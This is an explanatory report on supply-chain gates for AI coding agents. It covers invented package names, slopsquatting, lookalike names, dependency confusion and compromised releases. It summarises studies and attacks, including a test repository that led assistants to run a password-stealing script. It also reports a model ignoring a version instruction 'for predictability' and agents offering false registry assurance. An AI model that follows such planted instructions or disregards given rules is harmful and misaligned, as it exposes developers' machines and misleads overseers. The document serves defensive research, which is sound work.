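# Gating AI coding agents' new software dependencies against hallucinated and malicious packages

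## How a coding agent adds a package, and what a gate is

Most software reuses code that other people have published as packages. A developer who needs a package gives its name to a package manager, a tool that fetches it from a registry. A registry is a server that stores packages under unique names. The main public registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can open an account on either and publish a package under almost any unused name. An installed package generally runs with the same rights as the program that uses it, so an attacker who controls a package can read files and steal passwords on every machine that runs it. Security researchers call this a software supply chain attack.

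Coding agents now choose packages too. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a programming task. The harness, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Copilot CLI, is the program that runs the model's commands and applies permissions. An agent can request a package that does not exist, or one that an attacker published in the hope that someone would request it. A gate is a rule that stops such a package before it enters the machine or the project.

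### From request to merge

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "add PDF table extraction" to a Python project. The agent can write the code itself or reuse a package. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that agents had written by November 2025. Only 1.3% of them added a new dependency, and those added about six packages each. The study covers public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and omits packages that an agent tried but dropped before the pull request.

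Here the agent chooses Camelot, a Python library that reads tables out of PDF files, and needs its exact name on PyPI. That name is `camelot-py`, although programs load the library with `import camelot`. An unrelated configuration library is registered as `camelot`, so `pip install camelot` installs the wrong package. Camelot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains this to users who have made the mistake. Unless the agent looks up the name, it relies on what the model retained from training. Nobody registered `camelot` to deceive anyone, but the install command would look the same if somebody had.

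The agent then declares the dependency. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a design for checking what agents declare, distinguishes two ways of doing so. The agent can write the package into the manifest, the file that declares a project's dependencies (`requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml` in Python, `package.json` in JavaScript), or it can run a command that edits the manifest, such as `uv add camelot-py` with the Python package manager uv. According to Astral, which develops uv, this command also updates the lockfile and the installed environment.

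Next the package manager resolves the request, which means it picks a version, normally the latest release if the command doesn't specify one. It then does the same for every package that `camelot-py` needs, and for every package those need in turn. Camelot's *Installation* page mentions one of them, the image-processing library `opencv-python-headless`, and a build recipe on the code-hosting site Tangled lists eleven for version 1.0.9. Packages installed because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted them in 50 popular projects for each of ten registries. The npm projects declared 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8; for PyPI the figures were 4.2 and 6.1. Most of the packages a package manager installs are therefore ones that neither the developer nor the agent asked for by name.

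The package manager downloads the files, and some packages then run code, called an install script, before the project uses them. Packages such as `bcrypt` and `sqlite3` have a legitimate use for install scripts, which is to compile C++ code for the user's machine (Semgrep, *RIP post/preinstall scripts*). In Python, the nearest equivalent is the build code of a package that ships as source, which the resolver may have to run just to learn what the package depends on. Attackers like install scripts because the victim only has to install the package. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020) found that 56% of 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 acted on installation. npm version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* announced in July 2026, now runs install scripts only for packages that the project has explicitly allowed. Malicious code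 in the body of a package can still run on first import, and an agent that tests its own work will usually import the package within minutes.

The install leaves behind a lockfile, a generated file that records the exact version, source and hash of every package, including transitive ones. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if the file does. In npm's lockfile, `resolved` holds the download address, `integrity` holds the hash, and `hasInstallScript` marks packages that have an install script. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation tells developers to commit the file to the repository, so that everyone installs the same packages and changes to the dependency tree show up in review. The agent opens a pull request with the new code, the manifest and the lockfile, and someone merges it.

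A prompt can influence which package name the model chooses, but no rule can control that choice. Once the agent starts to act on it, a rule can block the package at several points.

| Moment | What a rule can check | Has the package's code run yet? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the manifest or issues a command | The names, versions and sources in that text | No |
| The resolver picks versions | Age, source and approval of every package in the tree | Usually not |
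| The package manager downloads the files | Hashes, signatures, contents | Usually not |
| Install scripts start | Whether the project allows scripts from this package | Only if the rule lets it |
| The program first imports the package | Which files and servers the process can reach | It is about to |
| Somebody merges the change | Differences in the manifest and lockfile | Yes, on the machine where the agent worked |

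### Four ways it goes wrong

A coding agent may invent a package name. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, define package hallucination as the generation of a name that matches no legitimate package in the registry. A hallucinated name does little harm by itself because the installation fails. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone registers the name and waits for another agent to produce it. This weakens the most obvious check, which is whether the name exists in the registry. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an invented package, `numpyfast`, which their tool rejects because it isn't on PyPI. If an attacker registered `numpyfast`, the same lookup would succeed.

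A lookalike name is easily confused with the name of an existing package. The best-known form is typosquatting, in which someone registers a slight misspelling of the real name. *AgentGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for lookalike names, also covers changed word order (`python-nmap` and `nmap-python`) and similar meaning (`bz2file` and `bzip`). An agent can also copy a person's mistake by installing from a file that contains a misspelled name. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a study of how agents follow project setup instructions, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) searched GitHub for `tdqm`, a misspelling of the progress-bar library `tqdm`. They found it in more than 960 `requirements.txt` files, a count they treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

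A package can also have the right name but come from the wrong source. *DONAPI* (2024) describes dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package on the public registry under the same name as one in a company's private registry, but with a higher version number. An installer that searches both registries then chooses the attacker's package. The `--extra-index-url` option of pip, the standard Python installer, makes this possible by adding a second server to the search, because pip takes the highest version from either. In the `torchtriton` attack, which also used dependency confusion, somebody published a package on PyPI under the name of an internal dependency of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and it stole SSH keys from people who ran the standard installation. The added server can also be the attacker's own, if a README tells the reader to add it.

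In a compromised release, the package name and the registry are both correct, but an attacker takes over a maintainer's account or build system and publishes a malicious version of the genuine package. Bagmar and Saraf cite the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in which users downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours.

A defence against packages with invented names can be useless against compromised releases, and vice versa. A package under an invented name has no earlier versions, few users and no entry on any list of approved packages. It also takes little effort to create. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) note in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* that an attacker who relies on name confusion need not break into anything, whereas subverting a legitimate package means compromising its accounts,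 code or build process. An attacker who manages this gains the package's whole reputation. LiteLLM would have passed any test of popularity or package age, and a company that used it would have had it on its approved list. Only the new version was suspect, so a gate has to check how long ago a version appeared, who built it and what changed in its code.

Those version checks do little against invented names. An attacker can register a name, let the package age past any waiting period and give every file a valid signature, because the package belongs to the attacker. The signatures in the design from *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) cover dependency confusion and stolen maintainer accounts. The paper leaves typosquatting out of scope because it is an attack on naming, which signing the distribution of packages does not address.

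### What a safe installation requires

Bagmar and Saraf state three properties that must hold for every package in an installation:

- INTENDED: the name matches the package that the developer actually needs.
- AUTHENTIC: the package comes from a trusted index, not from an attacker's server.
- SAFE: the requested version has no known unpatched vulnerability.

Invented and lookalike names violate INTENDED, and so does the harmless `camelot` mix-up. A wrong source violates AUTHENTIC. The compromised LiteLLM release has the right name and comes from the trusted registry. Until somebody discovers the malware and publishes an advisory, it also has no *known* vulnerability, so on a literal reading it meets all three conditions. To cover this case, SAFE has to mean that the version contains no known vulnerability and no malicious code, even if nobody has reported that code yet.

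Avoiding known vulnerabilities and avoiding malicious releases can require conflicting rules. Known vulnerabilities are mostly a problem of old versions, which agents do sometimes choose. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that 2.46% of agents' dependency changes selected a version with a known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% of humans' changes. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs. Most of those runs involved GitHub Actions, where the agent has no package manager command to look up the version; it never happened in the npm and PyPI runs. They propose rejecting any version specification that excludes the latest release. But on the day of a compromise, the latest release may be the attacker's, and a rule that makes agents wait before taking new versions conflicts with the one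 Sharma and colleagues propose.

### Hard gates, advice and warnings

Before coding agents, a person typed the install command and had a moment to look at it. Bagmar and Saraf argue that this pause, in which someone might notice an odd spelling or an unfamiliar server, has kept unchecked installation survivable. They measured no human baseline, and their own figures suggest that the pause was always a weak check. An obsolete package called `sklearn` still draws about 1.7 million downloads a month, which they attribute to developers who mean `scikit-learn`. They also cite an earlier count of 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. An agent with automatic approval removes even that weak check, because it runs the command at once and the developer first sees the package in the pull request, if at all.

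A hard gate replaces that pause with a fixed rule. Something other than the model enforces the rule: the harness, the package manager, a registry proxy (a server between the installer and the public registry that can refuse packages by policy), or a check on the merge. The rule is deterministic, so the same package under the same policy gets the same result however persuasive its README is, and the agent cannot waive it. If the gate cannot reach a decision, because the registry does not respond or the rule cannot determine what a command would install, it lets nothing through, so it will block some legitimate packages.

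One way to build such a rule is with a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command. In Claude Code, a hook that exits with status 2 blocks the command, and the model receives the hook's message in place of the command's output. The agent can then correct the name or version and try again, and the hook checks the new attempt. A hook enforces the rule only for the commands it inspects. Bagmar and Saraf built one that inspects `pip install` commands, but they acknowledge that it does not cover `uv sync`, which installs from the project's files without naming a package on the command line.

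A prompt can state the same rule as a gate, but the model can ignore it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, suggests telling coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues note that such requests sometimes work but guarantee nothing. In one of their runs without the hook, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked up the newest version of a database connector, found 26.7.0 and chose 9.7.0 anyway, "for predictability". It could disregard an instruction in the same way.

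Warnings after installation also fail, but because of their timing. npm, for example, automatically checks for known vulnerabilities but prints the result only once the packages are on disk. Bagmar and Saraf count it as a missed attack when an agent installs a bad package and then flags it. How much the delay matters depends on the package. If malicious code runs during installation, it may steal passwords before the warning appears. An old version with a known flaw usually does no harm until the program runs the faulty code, so a developer who reads the warning can still replace it before release.

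## How often models invent package names, and how often attackers register them

Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models invent package names, but they know much less about how often anyone registers those names. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting", a recent term for attacks that register invented names, and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on Mastodon.

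### The first large count

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. It tested 16 models that led a code benchmark in January 2024: three GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Half the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded Python and JavaScript packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

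A package's name can differ from the name used to import it, so the researchers collected package names in three ways. They read any install commands in the answer, showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required, and asked it which packages the original task would need. They then looked up each name in lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024, and counted any missing name as invented.

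The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The true rates may be higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would count as real.

To exploit an invented package name, an attacker needs the model to produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten answers for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating a few queries. Reducing the randomness of the model's output does not remove these names, since they are often its most probable output.

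In the same study, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker who registered one would mostly reach that model's users. The names were also hard to guess without querying a model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, so a filter for misspellings would miss most of them. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages recommended for the wrong language.

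*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin et al., 2025) instead measured the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. GPT-4o's rate was 3.52% in Python, 1.76% in JavaScript and 10.99% in Rust. IBM's much smaller Granite-3.0 reached 46.15% in Python. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the Rust rate is higher because models see less Rust in training and because its registry is small, so a plausible guess is less likely to match a real package. Rates for Python and JavaScript are therefore a poor guide to rates for less common languages.

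### The 2026 replication

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the prompts from the 2024 study and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). The results below come from version 4 of the paper, dated November 2026.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Generations with an invented name | Refused or returned no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
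| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The rate per generation is more useful for estimating how many tasks will involve an invented name. However, it can be low simply because a model often refuses. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per generation, but about 3.1% of its answers that contained code included an invented name.

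Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the best open models no longer lag, because DeepSeek V3.2 ranks among the commercial ones. The comparison over time is weaker than the identical prompts suggest, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages. A model might invent more names when listing packages than when writing code, so models could have become better or worse since 2024 despite the similar rates.

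Churilov has withdrawn some figures that press articles still repeat. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave hallucination rates of 4.62 to 6.10%. They also reported that all five models invented the same 127 names and that an outsider could register 53 of them. Those versions checked names against old package lists, so they counted packages published later as invented. They also counted correct import statements as errors when the module and the package had different names, as with `import camelot` and `camelot-py`.

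Version 4 checks the live registries instead. Churilov looked up every candidate name through two interfaces per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if every lookup failed to find it. If the package existed, he checked whether it was created before or after the model's answer. If it was created after, the model had invented the name and someone had since registered it.

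The corrected list contains 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who studies several models can therefore find a small group of names that are suggested to customers of four companies. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package, so a misspelling filter would work better on them than on the invented names of 2024.

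Churilov's rates don't describe coding agents directly, because he gave the models no search tools. An agent that looks up a name might correct it before installing anything. He also checked only `pip install` and `npm install` commands, not those of other package managers such as uv. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The five models are also no longer the newest. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the tests described earlier.

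Smaller models still invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist. The eight-model average rises to 32.3% if modules that come with Python, and need no installation, count as invented. Churilov checked for this counting error and found that it had not affected his rates. A team that runs a small model on its own machines should expect rates closer to those from 2024 than to Churilov's.

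### How many of the names someone registers

The same paper contains the best available count of registrations, which exists partly because Churilov accidentally published his list of names that all five models invented. On 29 April 2026 he sent the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, and the next day he mistakenly included it in the project's public repository, where it stayed until November. This let him test whether a public list of invented names leads people to register them. He wrote down the test before he checked the registries, although only his own records confirm the date.

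By 7 November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. The share was about 1% for both the published names (1 of 104) and the unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). In the main test, which compared published names with similar unpublished ones, the counts were 0 of 87 and 2 of 101. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, which would more than triple a base rate of 1%. Few people may have seen the list, since Churilov knows of only 20 downloads and one public copy.

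A registration is not necessarily an attack. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Security researchers register many such names, sometimes to protect users. Krishna and colleagues mention a harmless Ruby package, `arangodb`, whose description warns readers that they have just trusted ChatGPT without checking. Researchers also publish test packages that look like attacks. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers looking for bug bounties published 25 to 41% of the malicious packages added to the public OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025.

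Churilov also found that the models still suggest at least 23 names under which the registries had removed malware. He calls these names natural targets. Thirteen are on npm, which replaced each package with a placeholder that reserves the name, so the danger there has mostly passed. The other ten are on PyPI, which removed the malicious packages without leaving placeholders, so an attacker could try to register those names again.

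### What the registries' name rules block

Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload. Both restrict names, however, and these rules happen to stop some slopsquatting:

- Both registries reject names with a forbidden form, such as names that contain spaces.
- PyPI ignores differences in capital letters, hyphens, underscores and dots, so nobody can register a variant of an existing name that differs only in these.
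- PyPI also keeps a list of prohibited names.
- On npm, a name such as `@ember/service` belongs to a scope, the part before the slash, and only the scope's owner can publish there.
- npm's placeholders block names that previously carried malware.

PyPI's security team reviewed the more than 100 PyPI names on Churilov's original list and found that an outsider could register 41 of them, but it did not say which ones. Churilov has since corrected the list, and nobody has published how many of the 88 remaining PyPI names outsiders can register. On npm, outsiders can register 12 of the 16 names, and the other four belong to Ember's scope.

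None of these rules checks whether models invent a name, so the first person to request a plausible name can register it if it is unused, correctly formed and not on the prohibited list. A registry could block common invented names in advance, but it would have to keep testing new models, and its list would probably miss most invented names because they are rare.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company's developers ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 for code 10,000 times, under the conditions of Churilov's study. At 2.75%, about 275 answers contain an invented name. If someone has registered 1.1% of those names, about three answers name a package that now exists:

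10,000 × 0.0275 × 0.011 ≈ 3

These three answers lead to an infection only if someone installs the package and the package is malicious. If the one known case of malware was the only hostile registration among the 25, the expected number of dangerous answers falls to about 0.1. If all 22 uninspected packages were also hostile, it is about 2.8.

The calculation wrongly treats every invented name as equally common. Each of the 104 names that all five models invent appeared about 26 times in Churilov's data, while the others appeared fewer than two times on average. A sensible attacker would register the common ones. Ten average names from the group of 104 account for about 4% of all mentions of invented names. If an attacker registered those ten, the same 10,000 requests would produce about 11 hits instead of three. Nobody seems to have done this yet in Churilov's data, since the common names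 were no more likely to have been registered than the rare ones.

The registration rate also leaves out every name that someone registered before April 2026. When a model suggests such a name, the registry lookup finds a package that predates the answer, and Churilov counts the suggestion as correct. If attackers had already registered the most attractive names, his study would miss them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) suggests that this gap could be large for small models. About half of the wrong names produced by the small local models it tested already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. However, the prompts in that study included deliberate bait, and a low-quality package is not necessarily malicious.

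### Cases from the field

In the earliest well-known test, security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they repeatedly recommended installing a package called `huggingface-cli`, although the real tool is an optional part of another package. In January 2024 he published a harmless package under the invented name. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

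A download count doesn't show who downloaded a package or why. Automated mirrors and scanners fetch new packages, and a person could easily guess the name `huggingface-cli` without a model's help. Still, 30,000 downloads are far more than a package with no users would normally attract. Somebody was using the wrong name, whether they got it from a model, a colleague or instructions that a model had helped write.

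An invented name can also spread when people copy files that contain it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the spread of `react-codeshift`, a name that seems to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In October 2025 someone added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent reads before a certain task. At least two of these skills included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, and `npx` downloads a package and runs it immediately. Other people copied the files, mostly by copying the whole repository, until the command appeared in 237 repositories, although nobody had ever published the package.

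Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name himself on 14 January 2026. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and scanners, and the later ones to agents that followed the skill files. That is a reasonable guess, because downloads of other unused packages he had registered fell to zero after the first day. However, the counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package. No harm came of it, and none of the 237 repositories was a major project.

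The measured rates nevertheless miss cases like this one, because an agent that reads `react-codeshift` in a skill file is copying the name, not inventing it. It copies the name every time, so an attacker would not depend on the model repeating a mistake. People also write down names that don't exist. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* gives the example of `mikro-orm-esm`, a command in the documentation of the database library MikroORM that had no matching package. A gate has to catch such names whether a person or a model wrote them first.

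PhantomRaven is the best-known set of malicious packages that researchers have linked to hallucination. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Koi Security had found 126 of them on npm. An install script started the malware, which collected email addresses and details of the machine and of developers' build and test systems, then sent them to the attacker.

Koi says that the attacker chose names that language models invent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* quotes Koi's explanation that assistants suggest plausible names and that PhantomRaven "created those non-existent packages". The malware is well established, but Koi inferred the link to hallucination from the names. Firm proof would be a model's answer that contained one of the names before the attacker registered it, or records of an installation that followed a model's suggestion.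 Plausible names also deceive people who guess or misremember, so people could have installed these packages without a model suggesting them.

OpenSourceMalware gives another example, an npm package called Events Channel, which it describes as an invented name that someone had used for an attack. The package had 168,000 downloads and was still available after people had reported it. If that description is right, this case is far larger than any Churilov found. As with PhantomRaven, though, the download count does not show how many people learned the name from a model.

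### Invented repositories and agent skills

Models invent names most often outside the package registries. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied what happens when a user asks an agent to download a repository, for example with "clone librepods". A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's name, which users usually leave out, so the agent has to find or guess it. An attacker can register the guessed owner name and create a repository there for agents to download, an attack the researchers call HalluSquatting.

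Researchers asked six models for the download command of 15 repositories, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five famous repositories created before 2019, but in 92.4% for ten popular ones from 2025, probably because the newer repositories appeared after the models' training data ended. Attackers couldn't use most of the wrong answers because the guessed owner already existed, but in 27% of the answers about new repositories, the owner name was free to register. The models often repeated the repository's name as the owner, as in `librepods/librepods`, so an attacker could predict the address without querying a model.

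These rates fall sharply when an agent searches the web. In tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, which is a problem for any defence that relies on the model to check its own choices.

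Spira and colleagues then registered `librepods/librepods` and put a script in it that gathered password files and sent them to the researchers. They tested six coding assistants 20 times with each payload, using fake passwords. Every assistant fetched the false repository in at least 7 of 20 trials, and Windsurf did so in all 20. The complete attack, including the harmful action, succeeded in 20 to 65% of trials, though some assistants first needed a follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

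The team found similar behaviour with skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. When a user asked for "skill vetter", the assistant tried to install `vetter` instead of `skill-vetter` in 38 of 40 trials across four models. Across 14 skills, 127 of 140 trials (91%) led to a name that was available to register. The researchers picked these skills because their names seemed likely to cause confusion, so the 91% is not an estimate for ordinary skills.

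Neither result can be used to estimate how often models invent package names. A Python package usually has a single name, which many tutorials repeat, while a new GitHub repository has an owner whom the model may never have seen. The effect of age does apply to packages. Spracklen and colleagues also found more invented packages for recent topics, though the difference was only about 10%. An agent that works with new libraries is therefore likely to invent more names than the averages suggest.

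### A rare event or a cheap attack

The evidence so far suggests that slopsquatting is rare. Churilov found one registration with confirmed malware among 2,282 names over six months. Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` before any attacker did, and the HalluSquatting attacks took place in a test. By comparison, the compromised versions of LiteLLM described earlier spread widely within hours. An attacker who can take over a popular package has little reason to rely on hallucinated names.

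But most attackers cannot take over a popular package, and registering a name is free. Churilov's experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, and an attacker who wanted a few dozen common names would spend only a fraction of that. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Package Hallucinations* that with tens of millions of code completions a day, even a rate well below 1% would produce tens of thousands of invented names daily. Each name is an opportunity for an attacker, though the worked example shows that few currently lead to a registered package. The number of malicious packages under such names depends only on how many attackers decide to register them, so it could rise within days without any change in the models.

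The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because a victim who finds the malware may never learn that a model suggested the package. So the 1.1% is better read as a measure of activity in 2026 than as a forecast.

The few registered names matter more to the design of a gate than the many invented ones. In November 2026, a check on whether a package exists would have refused 2,257 of Churilov's 2,282 names, all of which would have failed to install anyway. It would have passed the other 25, including any that still carried malware. All 25 were less than seven months old, which a rule on package age can detect.

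## Relying on the model to check its own choices

The earliest place to stop a bad package name is the model, because a name it never writes never reaches the installer. This protection works with every package manager, requires no list to maintain, and has no rule that could block a legitimate package by mistake.

The model also has information that an outside rule lacks. A rule can check only the command `pip install tabula`, whereas the model can infer from the task that the developer wants to extract tables from PDF files. This kind of context was decisive in one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, where a program stopped and its error message included an instruction to install `data-utils`. That package exists on PyPI but has nothing to do with the project, so a registry lookup would not flag it. Every agent refused to install it in every run, and the transcripts show that agents noticed that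 it was in neither the manifest nor the README.

A gate would add little if models handled every kind of bad package this well. Researchers have tried to make models more reliable by retraining them, restricting what they can write, and giving them something to check their choices against.

### Restricting the model to known names

Retraining a model can reduce how often it invents packages, but it can also make the model worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues trained two open models further on answers without invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the share of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, DeepSeek Coder's success rate fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

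PackMonitor leaves the model unchanged and restricts its output instead. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that often contain several letters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. PackMonitor changes the scores while the model is writing a package name:

1. A parser follows the output. It ignores ordinary text and code, and switches the restriction on when `pip install` appears in a code block.
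2. PackMonitor holds a map of all permitted names, letter by letter (a deterministic finite automaton). The letters written so far mark a position on the map, and the map shows which letters can follow.
3. PackMonitor checks each token against the map. It allows the token only if the model could still complete at least one permitted name afterwards.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero.
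5. The model can end the name, with a space or a line break, only when the letters form a complete permitted name.

If ℓ(v) is the model's score for token v, and A(s) is the set of tokens allowed at position s on the map, the new score is:

ℓ′(v) = ℓ(v) if v is in A(s), and −∞ otherwise

Suppose the list contains only `tabula`, `tabula-py` and `tabulate`. Once the model has written `tabula`, it can only stop there, add `-py` or add `te`, so it cannot write `tabula-pdf`, however probable that name would be without the list.

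Liu and colleagues tested five open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, using a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. Without PackMonitor, between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. With it, the rate was zero for all five. Answers took 7 to 28% longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds. Building the map takes over four seconds, so PackMonitor builds it once and reloads it for each answer.

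The zero follows from the design, since the model cannot write a name outside the list, but it doesn't show that the model writes the right name. A model that has begun an invented name cannot go back, so it must finish with a real name that starts the same way. Liu and colleagues' example is `google-protobuf`, which a model might suggest for Google's Protocol Buffers library. PackMonitor would stop the model partway through and push it towards another package beginning with the same letters. That package would install without the error that the invented name would have caused. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the substitute is an unrelated package. The unchanged HumanEval scores they report don't show this either, because PackMonitor intervenes only after an install command.

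The method also covers little of what an agent does. Liu and colleagues tested `pip install` commands in chat answers, but an agent can also write package names into a manifest or a Dockerfile. Only the model's operator can change its scores, so customers of a hosted model would need the provider to adopt the method.

### How other defences compare

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven defences that need no retraining, but does not include PackMonitor. The study used eight open models with one to eight billion parameters and covered Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For each language, GPT-4o-mini turned the descriptions of 1,000 popular packages into programming tasks. The researchers asked each model to recommend packages for these tasks and ran every experiment three times.

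Five of the defences change how the model picks its next token. The simplest, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Others compare the model's predictions with those of a smaller model or of its own earlier layers, or let a second model take over when the first is uncertain. The sixth, self-refinement, has the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times. The seventh, retrieval, looks up five packages in a copy of the registry and adds them to the prompt.

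Averaged over all models and languages, 29.7% of the packages recommended with ordinary sampling did not exist. Retrieval reduced this to 18.1%, and greedy decoding and self-refinement each reduced it to 25.6%. DoLa, one of the layer-comparison methods, raised it to 38.0%. Retrieval had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but its effect depended heavily on the language. It lowered the rate by an average of 23.4 percentage points in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points in JavaScript. Seven of the eight models did worse in JavaScript with retrieval, and Gemma 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect the npm index or the way they searched it, but did not establish the cause. A team that adds retrieval should therefore measure how it changes the rate in the language they use.

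A model can also avoid invented names by recommending almost nothing. To detect this, the study scored how well the recommended packages matched those with the most similar descriptions. Greedy decoding did best of the methods scored this way, so it is a reasonable default for a small model without retrieval.

The researchers then wrote prompts that told the model to install and use a package that did not exist. An agent faces a similar situation when it reads a file that contains an invented name, such as the skill files with `react-codeshift`. With ordinary sampling, 46.6% to 92.5% of the packages in the answers were invented. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but even those rates were often high. Retrieval cut Gemma 4B's rate from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python, but only from 90.2% to 82.5% in Ruby. The methods that only change how the model picks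 tokens did poorly, since they add no facts about the registry and the prompt makes the invented name more probable.

These rates do not apply to the large models behind commercial agents, which invent far fewer package names. The ranking of the defences may still apply. Those that added outside facts or a second check held up best against a misleading prompt.

### Searches and registry lookups

Agents can already look up outside facts by searching the web or querying a registry. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 web-development tasks. Park then ran the ten tasks with the most invented package names by hand in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The agents invented about half as many names as the models alone. Cursor invented even fewer with three added tools: a documentation service, a planning aid and a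 web search.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Park chose the tasks on which the plain models had done worst, partly by chance, so almost any second test would have found fewer invented names. Cursor also still made mistakes, sometimes finding a term in a JavaScript project and assuming that a Python package had the same name. None of the three added tools queries PyPI directly, though Park describes them as a live check of each dependency. A direct query would have caught a name that exists only on npm. An agent may also skip the search, as Spira and colleagues found with repositories.

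A more basic flaw of querying the registry directly is that the query succeeds as soon as an attacker registers the name, as the `numpyfast` example showed. An agent that then reports "I confirmed that this package exists on PyPI" gives the developer a reason to stop checking, which Park calls a false sense of security. Any defence that copies the registry has the same flaw. When a team refreshes PackMonitor's list, the attacker's package becomes a permitted name. When the team refreshes a retrieval index, the package may appear among the suggestions, with a description that the attacker wrote. An outdated list is safer in this respect because it leaves out recently registered names.

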